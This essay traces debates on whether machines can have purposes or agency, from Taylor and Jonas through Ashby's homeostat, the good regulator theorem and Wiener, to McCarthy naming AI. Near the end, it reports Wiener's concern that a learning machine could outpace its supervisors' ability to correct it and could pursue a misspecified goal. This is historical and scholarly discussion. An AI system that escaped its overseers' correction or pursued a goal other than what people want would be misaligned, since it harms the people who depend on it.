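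Taylor's account has its own weakness. He did not want to restrict purpose to people who consciously think about their goals, so he used "belief" very broadly. He wrote that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. If a belief can require so little, it is less obvious why a machine could not have one, and Taylor relied on the reader to agree that it couldn't.

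He also observed that the cyberneticists' thesis was not new. The philosopher R. B. Perry had reviewed a nearly identical one in 1917, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. In 1914, Stevenson Smith had described many such devices without mentioning purpose, and called what they did "auto-adjustment". Smith's term covers everything the thermostat visibly does, so anyone who prefers "purpose" needs to explain what that word adds.

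### Jonas and the torpedo's pilot

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas took the cyberneticists' ambitions more seriously than Taylor had. Sachs (2022), in *Naturalized Teleology*, explains that Jonas was content to leave the engineering to engineers. He was interested in the claim that one set of concepts applied literally, not just by analogy, to machines, animals and thought, and he argued against it in a 1953 critique. He wrote that if the claim were right, it would give the world its first unified account of matter and mind since Aristotle's.

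Like Taylor, Jonas started with the definition of a goal as a final condition. Every organism eventually dies, and every isolated physical system tends towards maximum entropy, the state in which differences of energy have evened out and nothing further can happen. If being a final condition were enough to make something a goal, death would be the goal of all living things and maximum entropy would be the goal of every machine.

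Negative feedback offers a way to answer Jonas's objection. An animal drinks when it is short of water and finds shade when it is too hot. These corrections help keep it alive, and it has no similar mechanism that steers it toward death. But Rosenblueth and colleagues included feedback only in their definition of teleological behaviour, not in their definition of purposeful behaviour. Jonas's objection therefore holds against the definition of purposeful behaviour as they wrote it, but not against a version that includes feedback, as their own examples suggest it should.

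His next argument concerned the target-seeking torpedo, the standard example of a machine with a purpose of its own. Jonas asked the reader to imagine a man inside it, steering. The torpedo then moves with a purpose, but the purpose is the man's, and he takes it with him when he climbs out. The metal tube, motor and rudder he leaves behind have no purpose, just as they had none while he was on board. An engineer then replaces him with a mechanism that receives signals from the target and works the rudder. This mechanism is one more part of the same kind as the others, and Jonas saw no reason why it should give the whole torpedo a purpose when the pilot had not. On this argument, the torpedo serves somebody's purpose in both cases without having one of its own.

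This is almost the same as the car example. Rosenblueth and Wiener replaced a human with a mechanism, noticed that the behaviour stayed the same, and concluded that the purpose remained. Jonas made the same substitution and concluded that removing the human had removed the purpose. The substitution alone cannot settle the matter, because each side had already assumed its conclusion. Rosenblueth and Wiener treated purpose as a feature of how a thing behaves, while Jonas treated it as something that belongs to someone.

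### Wholes and parts

Jonas's argument appears to depend on the bad assumption that the torpedo can't have a purpose if none of its parts has one. Wholes often have properties that their parts lack. By the same reasoning, the pilot would have no purpose either, because no single cell in his brain intends to sink a ship.

Feedback loops supply a more modest counterexample. The ship in the worked example does not tend toward any heading when nobody steers it. Water resists its turning, but once it has stopped turning, nothing brings it back to its earlier heading. A controller on a workbench has no heading at all. When the two are connected, the ship returns to its setpoint each time a wave knocks it off. Neither component has this tendency on its own. If purpose were simply a tendency of this sort, replacing the pilot with a mechanism could create a purpose.

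Jonas can be read more carefully. While the pilot was on board, he was the only reason to say that anything in the torpedo had a purpose. Once he leaves, anyone who credits the whole machine with a purpose has to give another reason. This version assumes nothing false about parts and wholes, but it is weaker because it only asks for a reason. The 1943 paper had already given one, the feedback loop between the torpedo and its target. As Sachs reads him, Jonas thought that such a loop was at best necessary for purpose and never sufficient. Replacing the pilot does not prove this, so the claim needs support from an independent account of what the torpedo is missing.

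### Need

Jonas argued that the torpedo needs nothing. A feedback machine exists whether it is running or at rest. An organism must stay active to exist, because it constantly breaks down and rebuilds its own material, and it must get what it needs to do this from outside. Sachs quotes Jonas's phrase for this, "needful freedom", meaning that the organism keeps itself distinct from its surroundings but can do so only by depending on them. Food and danger therefore matter to it. On this view, having a purpose requires having needs, which only living things have.

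Jonas's contrast is intuitive, but less sharp than he made it. If a thermostat fails in January, only the people in the house suffer. But a dried-out tardigrade, an animal about a millimetre long or less, can lie for years with almost no metabolism and start moving again when somebody adds water. Until then, it is about as much at rest as a switched-off machine. Jonas could reply that the tardigrade isn't pursuing anything while it is dry either, and that it must resume its metabolism if it is to live. That seems fair, but it changes his claim from one about how organisms exist at every moment to one about how they exist when they act.

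Jonas held that our evidence about which things have needs comes from being alive ourselves. "Life can only be known by life", he wrote. According to Sachs, Jonas imagined an observer who knew all the laws of physics and nothing else, and thought this observer would see atoms passing through a region and never notice an animal there. In Jonas's view, people recognise an animal as a being with concerns because they have bodies and concerns themselves.

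This protects the claim from counterexamples, but if the evidence for need is a living observer's inside knowledge, no fact about how a machine works could count for or against the claim. Sachs reports that two philosophers, Villalobos and Ward, objected that Jonas read what he knew about the human case into all of life. Taylor had found the same fault in people who see goals in machines.

### Agency as self-maintenance

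Later theorists tried to keep Jonas's contrast without his appeal to inner experience. They proposed that some systems have needs because they must produce and repair the very parts that do the producing and repairing, a physical fact that anyone can describe from outside. Most of this work concerns agency, whereas Jonas and Taylor had argued about purpose.

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde gave an influential definition of agency in 2009, with three conditions. An agent must be an individual, which means that its own activity distinguishes it from its surroundings without an observer having to draw the boundary. It must be the source of some of its interactions, so being blown along by the wind does not count. And it must regulate those interactions by a norm, so that they can go well or badly for it. They base this norm on the agent's continued existence, so an agent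 in their sense is a self-maintaining system that regulates its interactions with its surroundings to keep itself going. A thermostat clearly fails the first condition, since its boundary is a plastic case that somebody made. It arguably fails the third as well, because a cold room is a failure only by the standard of whoever chose the setting.

The organisational account, which Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio set out in a 2015 book and Sachs summarises, defines self-maintenance more precisely. A constraint is a cause that reduces the ways a system can change, as a pipe limits where water can flow. Organisms are full of constraints that depend on one another. In a cell, enzymes speed up the reactions that make the membrane's materials, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together with the molecules they act on. Enzymes wear out and membranes decay, so neither would last long without the other.

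The condition can be drawn as a diagram, with an arrow from one constraint to another whenever the second depends on the first for its production or upkeep. Moreno and Mossio call the set closed when every constraint in it has at least one arrow coming in from the set and at least one going out to it. Such a set always contains a loop, because following the incoming arrows backwards through a finite number of constraints must eventually lead to one already visited. Energy and materials enter from outside and leave as heat and waste, so the cell is open to its surroundings even though its constraints form a closed set. Sachs argues that this openness supplies the "needful" half of Jonas's phrase and the closure supplies the freedom.

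A thermostat also has a loop, from the room through a heat-sensitive metal strip and a switch to the heater and back. But the parts of that loop only influence one another. The heater does not make the strip or repair it when it corrodes, and if the switch breaks, an electrician has to fix it. As Sachs writes, the circular causality of an organism is "not informational but constitutional". He agrees with the cyberneticists that circular causation could explain purpose, but thinks they identified the wrong kind.

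Simpler things than cells also keep themselves going. A candle flame melts the wax that climbs the wick and feeds it. Moreno and Mossio argue that the flame organises itself but does not determine itself, because it does not influence most of the conditions it depends on, such as the supply of wax. A cell controls some of the conditions it depends on by maintaining its membrane and absorbing food. Sachs admits in a note that it is not entirely clear why adding more constraints should turn a self-organising system into a self-determining one. If the two differ in degree, purpose is presumably a matter of degree too.

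Machines can also come close to meeting the conditions of the organisational account. Consider a thermostat and a boiler in a mountain hut. Without heat, frost would crack the thermostat's circuit board, and without the thermostat, the boiler would stay off and its pipes would burst. If maintenance includes protection from damage, each device maintains the other, yet few people would call the pair an agent. A defender of the account can reply that Moreno and Mossio require the constraints to generate one another as well as maintain one another, and neither device could replace the other's worn parts. This answer works, but the account then rests heavily on production, and a machine that only protected itself, however cleverly, would not qualify.

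In *What is Agency? A View from Autonomy Theory*, Virenque and Mossio (2023) define agency as the capacity of autonomous living beings to control their interactions with the environment, and to modulate their own organisation and behaviour, to maintain their own existence, which is their intrinsic goal. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* similarly holds that in the natural world only biological entities show agency or goal-directedness. It links the special properties of organisms to the precariousness of life, such as the need to find food and avoid being eaten.

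Organisms do not always act to maintain themselves. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies. If its goal is its own existence, the journey looks like a serious malfunction, yet it is among the most obviously purposeful things a fish does. Natural selection explains why salmon do this, and Virenque and Mossio list the relationship between agency and evolution among the challenges their theory faces. According to Sachs, defenders of the organisational account argue that selection cannot be the source of purpose because it can only act on organisms that already do things for their own maintenance. They may be right about the origin of purpose, but their argument does not explain the purpose of the salmon's journey.

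The helmsman is also a difficult case for this account. He is alive and has needs, so the account counts him as an agent. But an officer chose the heading he holds, and holding it to within a degree has very little to do with his metabolism. Self-maintenance might explain why things matter to him. It does not explain how a number someone else chose became his goal, or why such a number could never become a machine's goal.

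*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) gives the most elaborate recent version of the objection, distinguishing four conditions that other writers conflate. Autonomy is a system's regeneration of its own constraints from within. Goal-directedness is maintenance biased towards staying viable. Agency begins when such a system also adjusts its exchanges with the environment in anticipation of what may happen next. Open-endedness is the ability to rebuild the system's own range of possibilities, including the norms by which it counts as doing well. An organism could therefore be autonomous and pursue a goal without being an agent.

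The paper derives anticipation from the timing of self-repair. The constraints in a cell act, decay and get rebuilt at different speeds, so the system can never be complete at an instant and has to carry itself forward. The formal part of the paper starts from a diagram of a self-producing system, with one set of relations for fabricating parts and another for assembling them. Deleting relations from the diagram then shows which capacities disappear. The result is a partial order, in which some systems rank above others and some pairs cannot be ranked.

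In the 1943 paper, prediction was an optional refinement of purpose. López-Díaz and Gershenson consider anticipation essential to agency, but they require it to come from within a self-producing system, so adding a forecast to a thermostat would not make it an agent.

They criticise Moreno and Mossio for treating agency as a primitive feature of life, and Barandiaran and colleagues for identifying it with robust goal-directedness. The second approach is too permissive, they argue, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, although the norms for their persistence have different origins. This objection seems unfair to Barandiaran and colleagues, whose first condition already excludes the thermostat. It applies much better to the 1943 paper.

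López-Díaz and Gershenson are also more cautious than Jonas about machines. They agree that a user or designer gives a thermostat its function, while an organism's purposes have an internal basis. But they call this difference one diagnostic dimension among several and deny that it is enough to separate every organism from every possible machine. On a theory of this kind, the torpedo lacks agency because of how it works, not because it is a machine. They note that nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch. Such a cell would be an artefact, but it would presumably have needs.

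### Pickering's defence of the thermostat

Not everyone accepts that the thermostat's purposes are only borrowed. Pickering (2023), in the essay *What Is Agency?*, approaches the question from the sociology of science, where "agency" often just means doing something. His example is a series of experiments in the 1970s and 1980s in which physicists searched for free quarks. They levitated tiny grains of graphite, and later small steel cylinders, in a magnetic field, applied an electric field across them and watched how they moved. The grains repeatedly behaved in ways the physicists' theories had not predicted. The apparatus had agency in the minimal sense because it acted, but Pickering agrees that it had no goal, since only the people involved had purposes.

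Pickering argues that a thermostat is different because of how its parts fit together. The strip, the switch and the heater are each agents only in the minimal sense. When they are arranged in a closed loop with the room, they make up a higher-level agent with the intrinsic goal of keeping the temperature constant. This directly answers Jonas on parts and wholes, although Pickering does not mention him, because it attributes the purpose to the arrangement rather than to any of the parts. Pickering says the same of two British machines of 1948, Grey Walter's light-seeking robot tortoises and Ross Ashby's homeostat, which rearranged its own circuits at random until it reached equilibrium.

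Pickering names as his opponent the philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson, who wrote in 2013 that the most significant difference between organisms and machines is that organisms are intrinsically purposive and machines extrinsically so. Pickering finds it "forced" to deny that thermostats, tortoises and homeostats have intrinsic purposes. He doesn't argue the point at length, and they seem to mean different things by "intrinsic". For Pickering, a goal is intrinsic if the system's own organisation pursues it without outside help. Nicholson asks where the goal comes from and whose good it serves, so a thermostat's goal can be intrinsic in Pickering's sense but not in Nicholson's.

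Something can serve another's purpose and also have purposes of its own. People breed and train guide dogs to serve a human purpose, but the dogs also want to eat. The fact that an engineer built a thermostat for a reason therefore does not prove that the thermostat has no purpose of its own. A critic would need something like the argument from need to show that it has none.

Pickering finds another difference harder to contest. Organisms are self-organising systems that exist far from thermodynamic equilibrium, and machines, including cybernetic ones, are not. A thermostat can sit in a drawer for a year, close to equilibrium, and remain a thermostat, but a mouse soon dies if it stops exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings. This dependence is the physical half of what Jonas meant by need, leaving out concern. Candle flames and hurricanes also depend on such exchange, so the organisational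 account adds closure to exclude them.

Pickering thinks the importance of the difference depends on why one draws it. It matters a great deal to a biologist who wants to know what life is, but an engineer who wants to know whether a device will keep correcting its errors can ignore it. Pickering also doubts that the difference follows the boundary between the living and the non-living. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the British cyberneticists Stafford Beer and Gordon Pask experimented with metal threads that grew in an electrically charged solution. The threads were not alive, but they organised and re-created themselves far from equilibrium.

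## Machines that change their own settings, 1948 to 1970

Pickering's two British examples are the tortoises, built by Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, and the homeostat, built by Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist. Each man hoped to learn how a nervous system might work by building something much simpler, and their machines did things that no governor or thermostat could do.

### Grey Walter's tortoises

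Walter saw no practical way to build a model with as many parts as the brain, which he said had 10 billion cells. He suspected that the richness of behaviour depends less on the number of parts than on the number of ways they can connect, and he decided to test this with two parts. By his count, two parts allow seven patterns of activity: neither is active, only the first is, only the second is, both are active independently, the first drives the second, the second drives the first, or each drives the other in turn.

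In *The first biologically inspired robots*, Holland (2003) reconstructs the machines from Walter's unpublished notes and photographs. Each tortoise had three wheels under a shell. One motor drove the front wheel, and another steered it by turning it in one direction only. A photocell turned with the front wheel, so it always pointed in the direction of travel. The shell hung on a rubber mount, and a bump or a steep slope pushed it against a switch. Two valves (vacuum tubes) amplified the signal from the photocell, and two relays switched power between the motors.

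This was enough to produce four patterns of behaviour. In the dark, the steering motor ran continuously while the drive motor ran at half speed, so the tortoise looped across the floor like a point on the rim of a rolling wheel. When a moderate light reached the photocell, one relay stopped the steering and put the drive at full speed. The front wheel stayed at the same angle, so the tortoise usually drifted off line until it lost the light. The steering then restarted and ran until the photocell picked up the light again, which left the tortoise pointing a little closer to it. A very bright light also tripped the other relay, which restarted the steering and made the tortoise veer away.

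A bump connected the output of the second valve back to the input of the first, which turned the amplifier into an oscillator. The relays then opened and closed about once a second, and the tortoise butted, turned and recoiled until it was clear. During this time no signal from the photocell could get through. Walter compared the light-seeking to a thermostat, since both use negative feedback, and pointed out that the oscillation came from positive feedback. The oscillation got the machine out of corners, although in Jenkin's governor oscillation had been a fault.

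Walter made large claims for these circuits. When he placed a tortoise midway between two equal lights, it went to one and later to the other, because its rotating photocell always detected one of them first. He called this free will, in the sense of unpredictability, although his own notes describe the mechanism as deterministic. In front of a mirror, the tortoise jigged and its headlamp flickered. The lamp was lit only while the steering motor ran, so detecting the reflection put the lamp out. The reflection then disappeared, and the lamp lit again. Walter wrote that the same behaviour in an animal might count as evidence of "some degree of self-awareness" (quoted in Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics*).

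The photographs are less impressive. Walter put candles on the tortoises' backs to trace their paths, and Holland notes that in the mirror photograph the candle is by far the brightest light. The candle stays lit when a photocell detects it. The path looks nothing like the published drawing of the mirror dance. According to the University of the West of England's *The Grey Walter Online Archive*, the first two tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, needed frequent attention, and Walter's technician built six better ones in 1951.

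Walter's scheme for recharging his tortoises bears on Jonas's argument that machines need nothing. As a tortoise's battery ran down, its amplifier weakened, so a lamp that used to repel it began to attract it. Walter put such a lamp in a hutch with a charger. A tortoise with a low battery was supposed to enter, recharge, and leave once the lamp repelled it again. The scheme is sound in principle, but Holland found no record that the whole cycle ever worked. The lamp eventually set the hutch on fire, and the replacement hutch had no charger. Jonas would also have thought it decisive that a tortoise with a dead battery could have lasted indefinitely on a shelf.

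The tortoises were purposeful in the 1943 sense, and they switched between several kinds of behaviour. But the wiring fixed which signal produced which behaviour, and nothing that happened to a tortoise could change those connections. Walter admitted in his notes that they could not learn from experience, though he built a separate learning circuit that he could add to one.

### Ashby's homeostat

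Ashby finished his homeostat in 1948. As Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, describes it, the machine consisted of four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top that could swing to either side of a central position. A wire on the magnet dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, and the voltage it picked up depended on where the magnet was. Each unit therefore sent out a current roughly proportional to its magnet's deviation. This current went to the other three units and back to its own, where it passed through coils that pushed the magnets. The push on any one magnet was approximately

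a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + a₄x₄

where x₁ to x₄ are the deviations of the four magnets and the a's are that unit's settings. Each setting needed one control for its sign and another for its size, which makes 32 controls on the whole machine.

With some settings, the four magnets move to the centre and resist being displaced, while with others each movement amplifies the next and the magnets move away from the centre faster and faster. So far, this is ordinary feedback with more variables, and a person still has to find the settings that make the magnets stable.

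Ashby then gave each unit a stepping switch so that its settings could change without a person adjusting them. Each of the switch's 25 positions replaced the hand controls with a different ready-made set of values. He copied these values from a published table of random numbers, which was the only source of randomness, and the finished machine was deterministic. When a magnet swung about 45° from the centre, a relay closed and that unit's switch began to step. It stopped when the magnet came back within the limit. Four switches give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, the figure in *Design for a Brain*.

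The 45° limit corresponds to a limit on what Ashby called an animal's "essential variables", the quantities, such as body temperature, that it must keep within bounds to survive. He proposed that the nervous system begins to change its own connections when one of these variables strays far from normal, but before the deviation is fatal.

In one test, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and then reversed the connection by hand. The magnet swung away from its central position, the switch stepped once, and the new value happened to make the unit stable. He reversed the connection again, and this time three values failed before a fourth succeeded. In another test, he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of until he had built the machine. The homeostat became unstable, and its switches stepped until it settled. When he removed the fibre, it became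 unstable again, because the new settings suited only magnets that moved together.

Ashby called this property ultrastability. An ultrastable system has an inner feedback loop, here the magnets and coils, which constantly corrects small disturbances. It also has an outer loop, which changes the inner loop's settings only when a variable crosses its limit. Asaro reports in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that Ashby called his trial-and-error mechanism a "functional circuit" before he recognised it as feedback.

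Ashby illustrated the advantage with an automatic pilot whose ailerons had been connected in reverse. After a small disturbance, the pilot would increase the roll "and would persist in its wrong action to the very end". A homeostat would also increase the roll at first. But once the roll passed a limit, the homeostat would change its settings until one combination brought the aircraft level.

The three-term controller could not correct this fault, but the remedy can be tried on the ship in the worked example. Suppose there is no wind, the rudder is wired backwards, and the controller has its proportional and yaw-rate terms. If the ship starts at rest 1° off its heading, the error reaches 10° after about 13 seconds. The remedy is a switch that reverses the rudder signal whenever the error passes 10°. By then the ship is turning at 2.4° per second, so it swings on to about 13° before it comes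 back and settles.

In this example, the ship stays beyond the limit for more than seven seconds after the correct setting is in place. A switch that stepped again every two seconds would discard that setting before it had time to work. Someone therefore has to choose a waiting time as well, based on how quickly the ship responds. The outer loop also does nothing until the ship has passed the limit, whereas the adaptive autopilots that engineers built later adjust their gains as they go.

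### Whether blind search is learning

Ashby thought an ultrastable machine could be trained, and he acted as the trainer. He linked three units and pushed the first magnet, wanting the second to move the opposite way. Whenever it moved the same way, he punished the machine by forcing the third magnet to an extreme position, which made the switches step. After two punishments the second magnet moved as he wanted, and it kept doing so in later tests.

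Wiener proposed a criterion in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that would count a machine's changing its own settings as learning. If a machine uses the results of its past performance only as numbers for correcting itself, it has the simple feedback of the control engineers. If the results can change "the general method and pattern of performance", he thought the process might well be called learning. His examples included a Dutch telephone system that adapted its service to the calls each subscriber made most often.

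However, the line between control and learning is hard to draw. The blog post *Wiener on control versus learning* (2010) calls it a strange distinction. In the homeostat, for example, a change of "method" is only a change in some numbers. Di Paolo (2006) explains in lecture notes that an ultrastable system can be described equally well as a complex regulator that withstands both small pushes and occasional changes to its parameters, or as a simple regulator that reorganises itself when its parameters change. It has learned only under the second description. Both descriptions are possible because a parameter is just a variable that changes more slowly than the others. Ashby also wrote that an ultrastable system is not essentially different from an ordinary stable one if the switch positions are counted among its variables.

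It seems more useful to ask whether experience makes the machine quicker the next time. Ashby described an experiment in which the psychologist Mowrer put a rat on an electrified grill with a pedal that stopped the shocks. At first the rat jumped, squealed and bit the grill until it happened to press the pedal. After about ten trials it usually went straight to the pedal. The homeostat does not improve in this way. In the test with a single unit, Ashby's second reversal restored the original connection, so the value that had worked at the start would have worked again. But the machine had kept no record of that value, and it tried three bad ones before it reached a good one.

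Ashby built this blindness into his definition of trial and error, under which each new trial is "not specially related" to the one before and no better than it. He argued separately that organisms must be ultrastable, because if an animal behaves regularly in one way and later regularly in another, something inside it must have changed from one steady value to another. This is a good argument that animals contain something like a switch, but it does not show that they choose new settings blindly.

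Blind search is also slow. At one combination per second, trying all 390,625 would take four and a half days, and the homeostat settled quickly only because many of its combinations were stable. Ashby saw that ultrastability reduces the designer's work. The designer of an ordinary linear system with a thousand variables must set at least a thousand parameters correctly, while an ultrastable system can be specified with only about six facts. But the system must then spend time searching for settings that work. If each of the thousand variables had an even chance of being right, and all had to be right at once, one trial in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would succeed.

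The homeostat has a small claim to intelligence because it solved problems that its builder had not foreseen, though its method would fail on large ones. It found its own means of keeping the magnets near the centre, but Ashby had chosen that goal for it by wiring in the relay that set the limit at 45°. Wiener was therefore too generous when he praised it as a mechanism that "seeks for its own purpose through a process of learning".

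### The law of requisite variety

Ashby also asked how much any regulator can achieve, however it comes by its settings. His answer, which he published in 1956, counts the distinguishable states of things and calls the count their variety. He presented it as a game in which a disturbance moves first, the regulator sees the move and replies, and a table gives the outcome. Here is a table for a ship, in which a gust and the rudder each shift the heading by 3° or leave it alone:

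| | Rudder shifts bow to starboard | Rudder amidships | Rudder shifts bow to port |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gust to port | 0° | 3° port | 6° port |
| No gust | 3° starboard | 0° | 3° port |
| Gust to starboard | 6° starboard | 3° starboard | 0° |

A helmsman with all three rudder positions can get a heading of 0° every time. Without the middle position, he can't get 0° when there is no gust, so the heading will take at least two values. If the rudder is stuck in one position, each of the three wind conditions produces a different heading.

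The general rule follows from the fact that no column contains the same outcome twice. Whenever one response has to serve two disturbances, it produces two outcomes. With D disturbances and R responses, at least one response must serve D/R disturbances or more, so there are at least D/R outcomes. The Cybernetics Society quotes Ashby's short version, "only variety can destroy variety". If V measures variety in logarithms, so that division becomes subtraction, the law takes the form given in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*:

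V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where E stands for the outcomes and K for buffering, meaning anything that absorbs disturbances passively. Ashby's example of buffering was the shell of a real tortoise. He contrasted it with a fencer who wears no armour and has to meet every thrust with the right parry.

The law is easy to over-apply because it counts only disturbances that need different responses. A thermostat can respond to every cause of cold by turning on the same heater, because they all lower the temperature. The law also gives only the minimum number of responses needed for control, and having that many doesn't guarantee control. Three rudder positions are no use to a helmsman who cannot tell which way the gust is pushing.

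Ashby observed that a good automatic pilot keeps the passengers from knowing whether the air outside is gusty. If the pilot relies on feedback alone, its only signal is the error, so the better it works, the less information it receives. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, therefore called control by error "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method". Their example was a cow, whose brain raises heat production when its blood cools. But if icy air blows on the cow's skin, the nervous system responds to the cold skin before the blood cools, and the brain's temperature rises without falling first.

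### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant was an engineer at the University of Illinois, where Ashby also worked by then. The title of their 1970 paper, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System," is a slogan that people still quote as proof that anything that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them. Conant and Ashby encouraged this reading by writing that the theorem made model-building compulsory where it had been optional, and that a brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models.

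In Conant and Ashby's proof, the system takes each state s with a fixed probability. The regulator makes a response r, possibly at random, and s and r together determine an outcome. They call a regulator optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how scattered they are. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, two with probabilities of 75% and 25% have 0.81 bits, and a single certain outcome has none.

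Suppose that in one state an optimal regulator sometimes chose a response leading to 0° and sometimes one leading to 3°. Shifting some probability towards whichever outcome was already more common overall would make the outcome probabilities more unequal and lower the entropy, so the regulator would not have been optimal. So all the responses an optimal regulator makes in a given state must lead to the same outcome. It can therefore always use just one of them without raising the entropy. This gives a rule that assigns one response to each state, a mapping h from S to R. Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system.

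For the ship in the table, the whole model is a list with three entries: gust to port, rudder to starboard; no gust, rudder amidships; gust to starboard, rudder to port. Nobody could use this list to predict the weather or how the ship will turn. The word "every" in the title is also wrong by the paper's own account, since the theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby admitted that other regulators may do equally well without being models, but called them unnecessarily complex. The word "good" is odd too, because a ship that always ends up 3° off course has a heading with zero entropy, so it counts as perfectly regulated.

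In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) also object to "every", and add that researchers in artificial life have built many machines that do their tasks with no apparent model. Walter's tortoises, which reached a lamp without any record of where it was, seem to be an early example. Virgo and colleagues keep the slogan but change what "model" means.

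They start with an agent and an environment, each of which moves from state to state, and an observer who decides which combinations of states are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good combinations that the pair never leaves once it is inside. For each state x of the agent, this set R picks out the states y of the environment that can occur alongside it:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

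The observer can treat ψ(x) as what the agent in state x believes about its environment. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently, as they would for a person who knew how the environment worked, took account of each sensor reading, and could forget some of what the reading showed.

For example, a thermostat might have a good range of 19 to 25°C, in a room that warms by one degree a minute with the heater on and cools by one degree a minute with it off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 24° or above and on at 20° or below. If the heater starts on with the room at 20°, 21°, 22° or 23°, the room will always be at one of those temperatures when the heater is on, and at 21°, 22°, 23° or 24° when it is off. An observer can then say that while the heater is on, the thermostat believes the room is between 20° and 23°. A person who read 22° would know the exact temperature,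 but a device with two states can retain almost none of that information. The observer could also have chosen a larger set, with the heater on from 19° to 24° and off from 20° to 25°, and credited the same thermostat with vaguer beliefs.

On this definition, even a doorstop has a model. It has only one state, so its "belief" about the room never changes. At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues describe a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, and whose beliefs depend on everything the detective has learned so far. They think many systems lie in between, but they leave how to measure where each one falls to later work.

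The 2025 theorem is sounder than the 1970 one, but it does not distinguish an intelligent agent, such as a detective, from a passive object, such as a doorstop. A theorem about agents that can achieve many different goals requires a much less trivial model. Like the 1943 definition of purpose, the 2025 theorem depends on an observer, who now interprets the system's beliefs as well as its goals. Virgo and colleagues reply that the choice of interpretation is not arbitrary, because the patterns that make it possible are real properties of the system.

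### Wiener on learning machines and their purposes

Wiener had also moved on from fixed feedback loops. In the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*, he urged his colleagues to turn to newer ideas than the simple linear feedbacks that had first drawn attention to the field. By then he was most interested in machines that played games.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. His main evidence was a checkers program from IBM. A simple game-playing machine scores each move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then plays the move with the highest score. Wiener called this a rigid policy. The IBM program periodically stopped to work out from its past games which weights would have corresponded best to winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play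 and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it, although it was still clumsy in the endgame, where its usual strategy no longer suited the board.

The checkers program improved on the homeostat by using a record of what had happened before to choose its new weights, rather than drawing them at random. Wiener ranked machines by level. Machines at the lowest level follow a fixed policy, and those at the next improve their policy by learning. He saw no definite limit to how many levels engineers might add. A three-term autopilot belongs at the lowest level, and one that retuned its own gains from a record of past voyages would belong one level higher.

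Wiener thought, based on control theory, that learning made machines dangerous as well as effective. People who supervise a machine are part of a feedback loop, and to correct the machine they need to know what it is doing while they can still act. He compared supervisors without this information to patients who have lost the sense of where their limbs are. If a machine works faster than its supervisors can follow, using tactics it has developed itself, they may not know to switch it off until it is too late.

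Wiener wrote that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, "the purpose put into the machine" has to be what we actually want and not just something that resembles it. He gave the example of a learning machine that trains for nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins the game on points but destroys the country.

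His other example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it. The factory doesn't need to learn for this to happen, so a fixed controller can have the wrong purpose too. Learning makes the problem worse because nobody can list in advance what the machine might do. The checkers program changed its weights but not its aim of winning, and the homeostat likewise never changed its own limit.

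Wiener compared the situation to slavery, which he thought self-contradictory as well as cruel. An owner wants a slave who is intelligent enough to be useful but also wholly obedient, and Wiener held that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. A helmsman who refuses to steer onto a reef is more useful than an autopilot, which obeys every order.

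## The break between AI and cybernetics, and the thermostat's beliefs

Arthur Samuel at IBM wrote the checkers program that impressed Wiener. At a meeting at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, it was one of only two projects with results from a running program. The organisers called their subject artificial intelligence, a name one of them had chosen partly to avoid association with Wiener.

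### The name and the reasons for it

That organiser was John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth. The Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007) credits him with coining the term in his 1955 proposal for the meeting, though he vaguely remembered having come across it before. Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* quotes the proposal's starting conjecture that people could, in principle, describe learning and all other parts of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to imitate them.

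The meeting was a disappointment as joint research. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy (1987) recalled that the Rockefeller Foundation gave half of the $15,000 he had asked for, some people never came, and those who did mostly carried on with their own approaches. According to Mitchell in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, the meeting did distinguish the new field from several related efforts and define its main areas of work.

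McCarthy gave two explanations of the name "artificial intelligence", both about thirty years after the event. In the 1987 account, he and the information theorist Claude Shannon had been collecting papers for the volume that became *Automata Studies*. Shannon wanted a modest title and thought that any mention of machine intelligence would seem arrogant. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, so for the summer meeting he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". Wiener does not appear in this account. In his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1988) wrote that he chose the new term partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its concentration on analog feedback, meaning feedback through continuously varying signals, was misguided. He also wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him.

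Both explanations may be true, though McCarthy admitted that the earlier one relied on his memory alone. The second combines a personal reason with an intellectual one, and programming was also part of the intellectual reason. Walter and Ashby had built a new machine for each idea. McCarthy thought the key to AI was to program a general-purpose computer, and believed that Wiener, Ashby and the other leading cyberneticists had not thought in those terms. Alan Turing had done so in a 1950 paper, but when McCarthy later asked a panel which of them had read it early in their AI work, none had.

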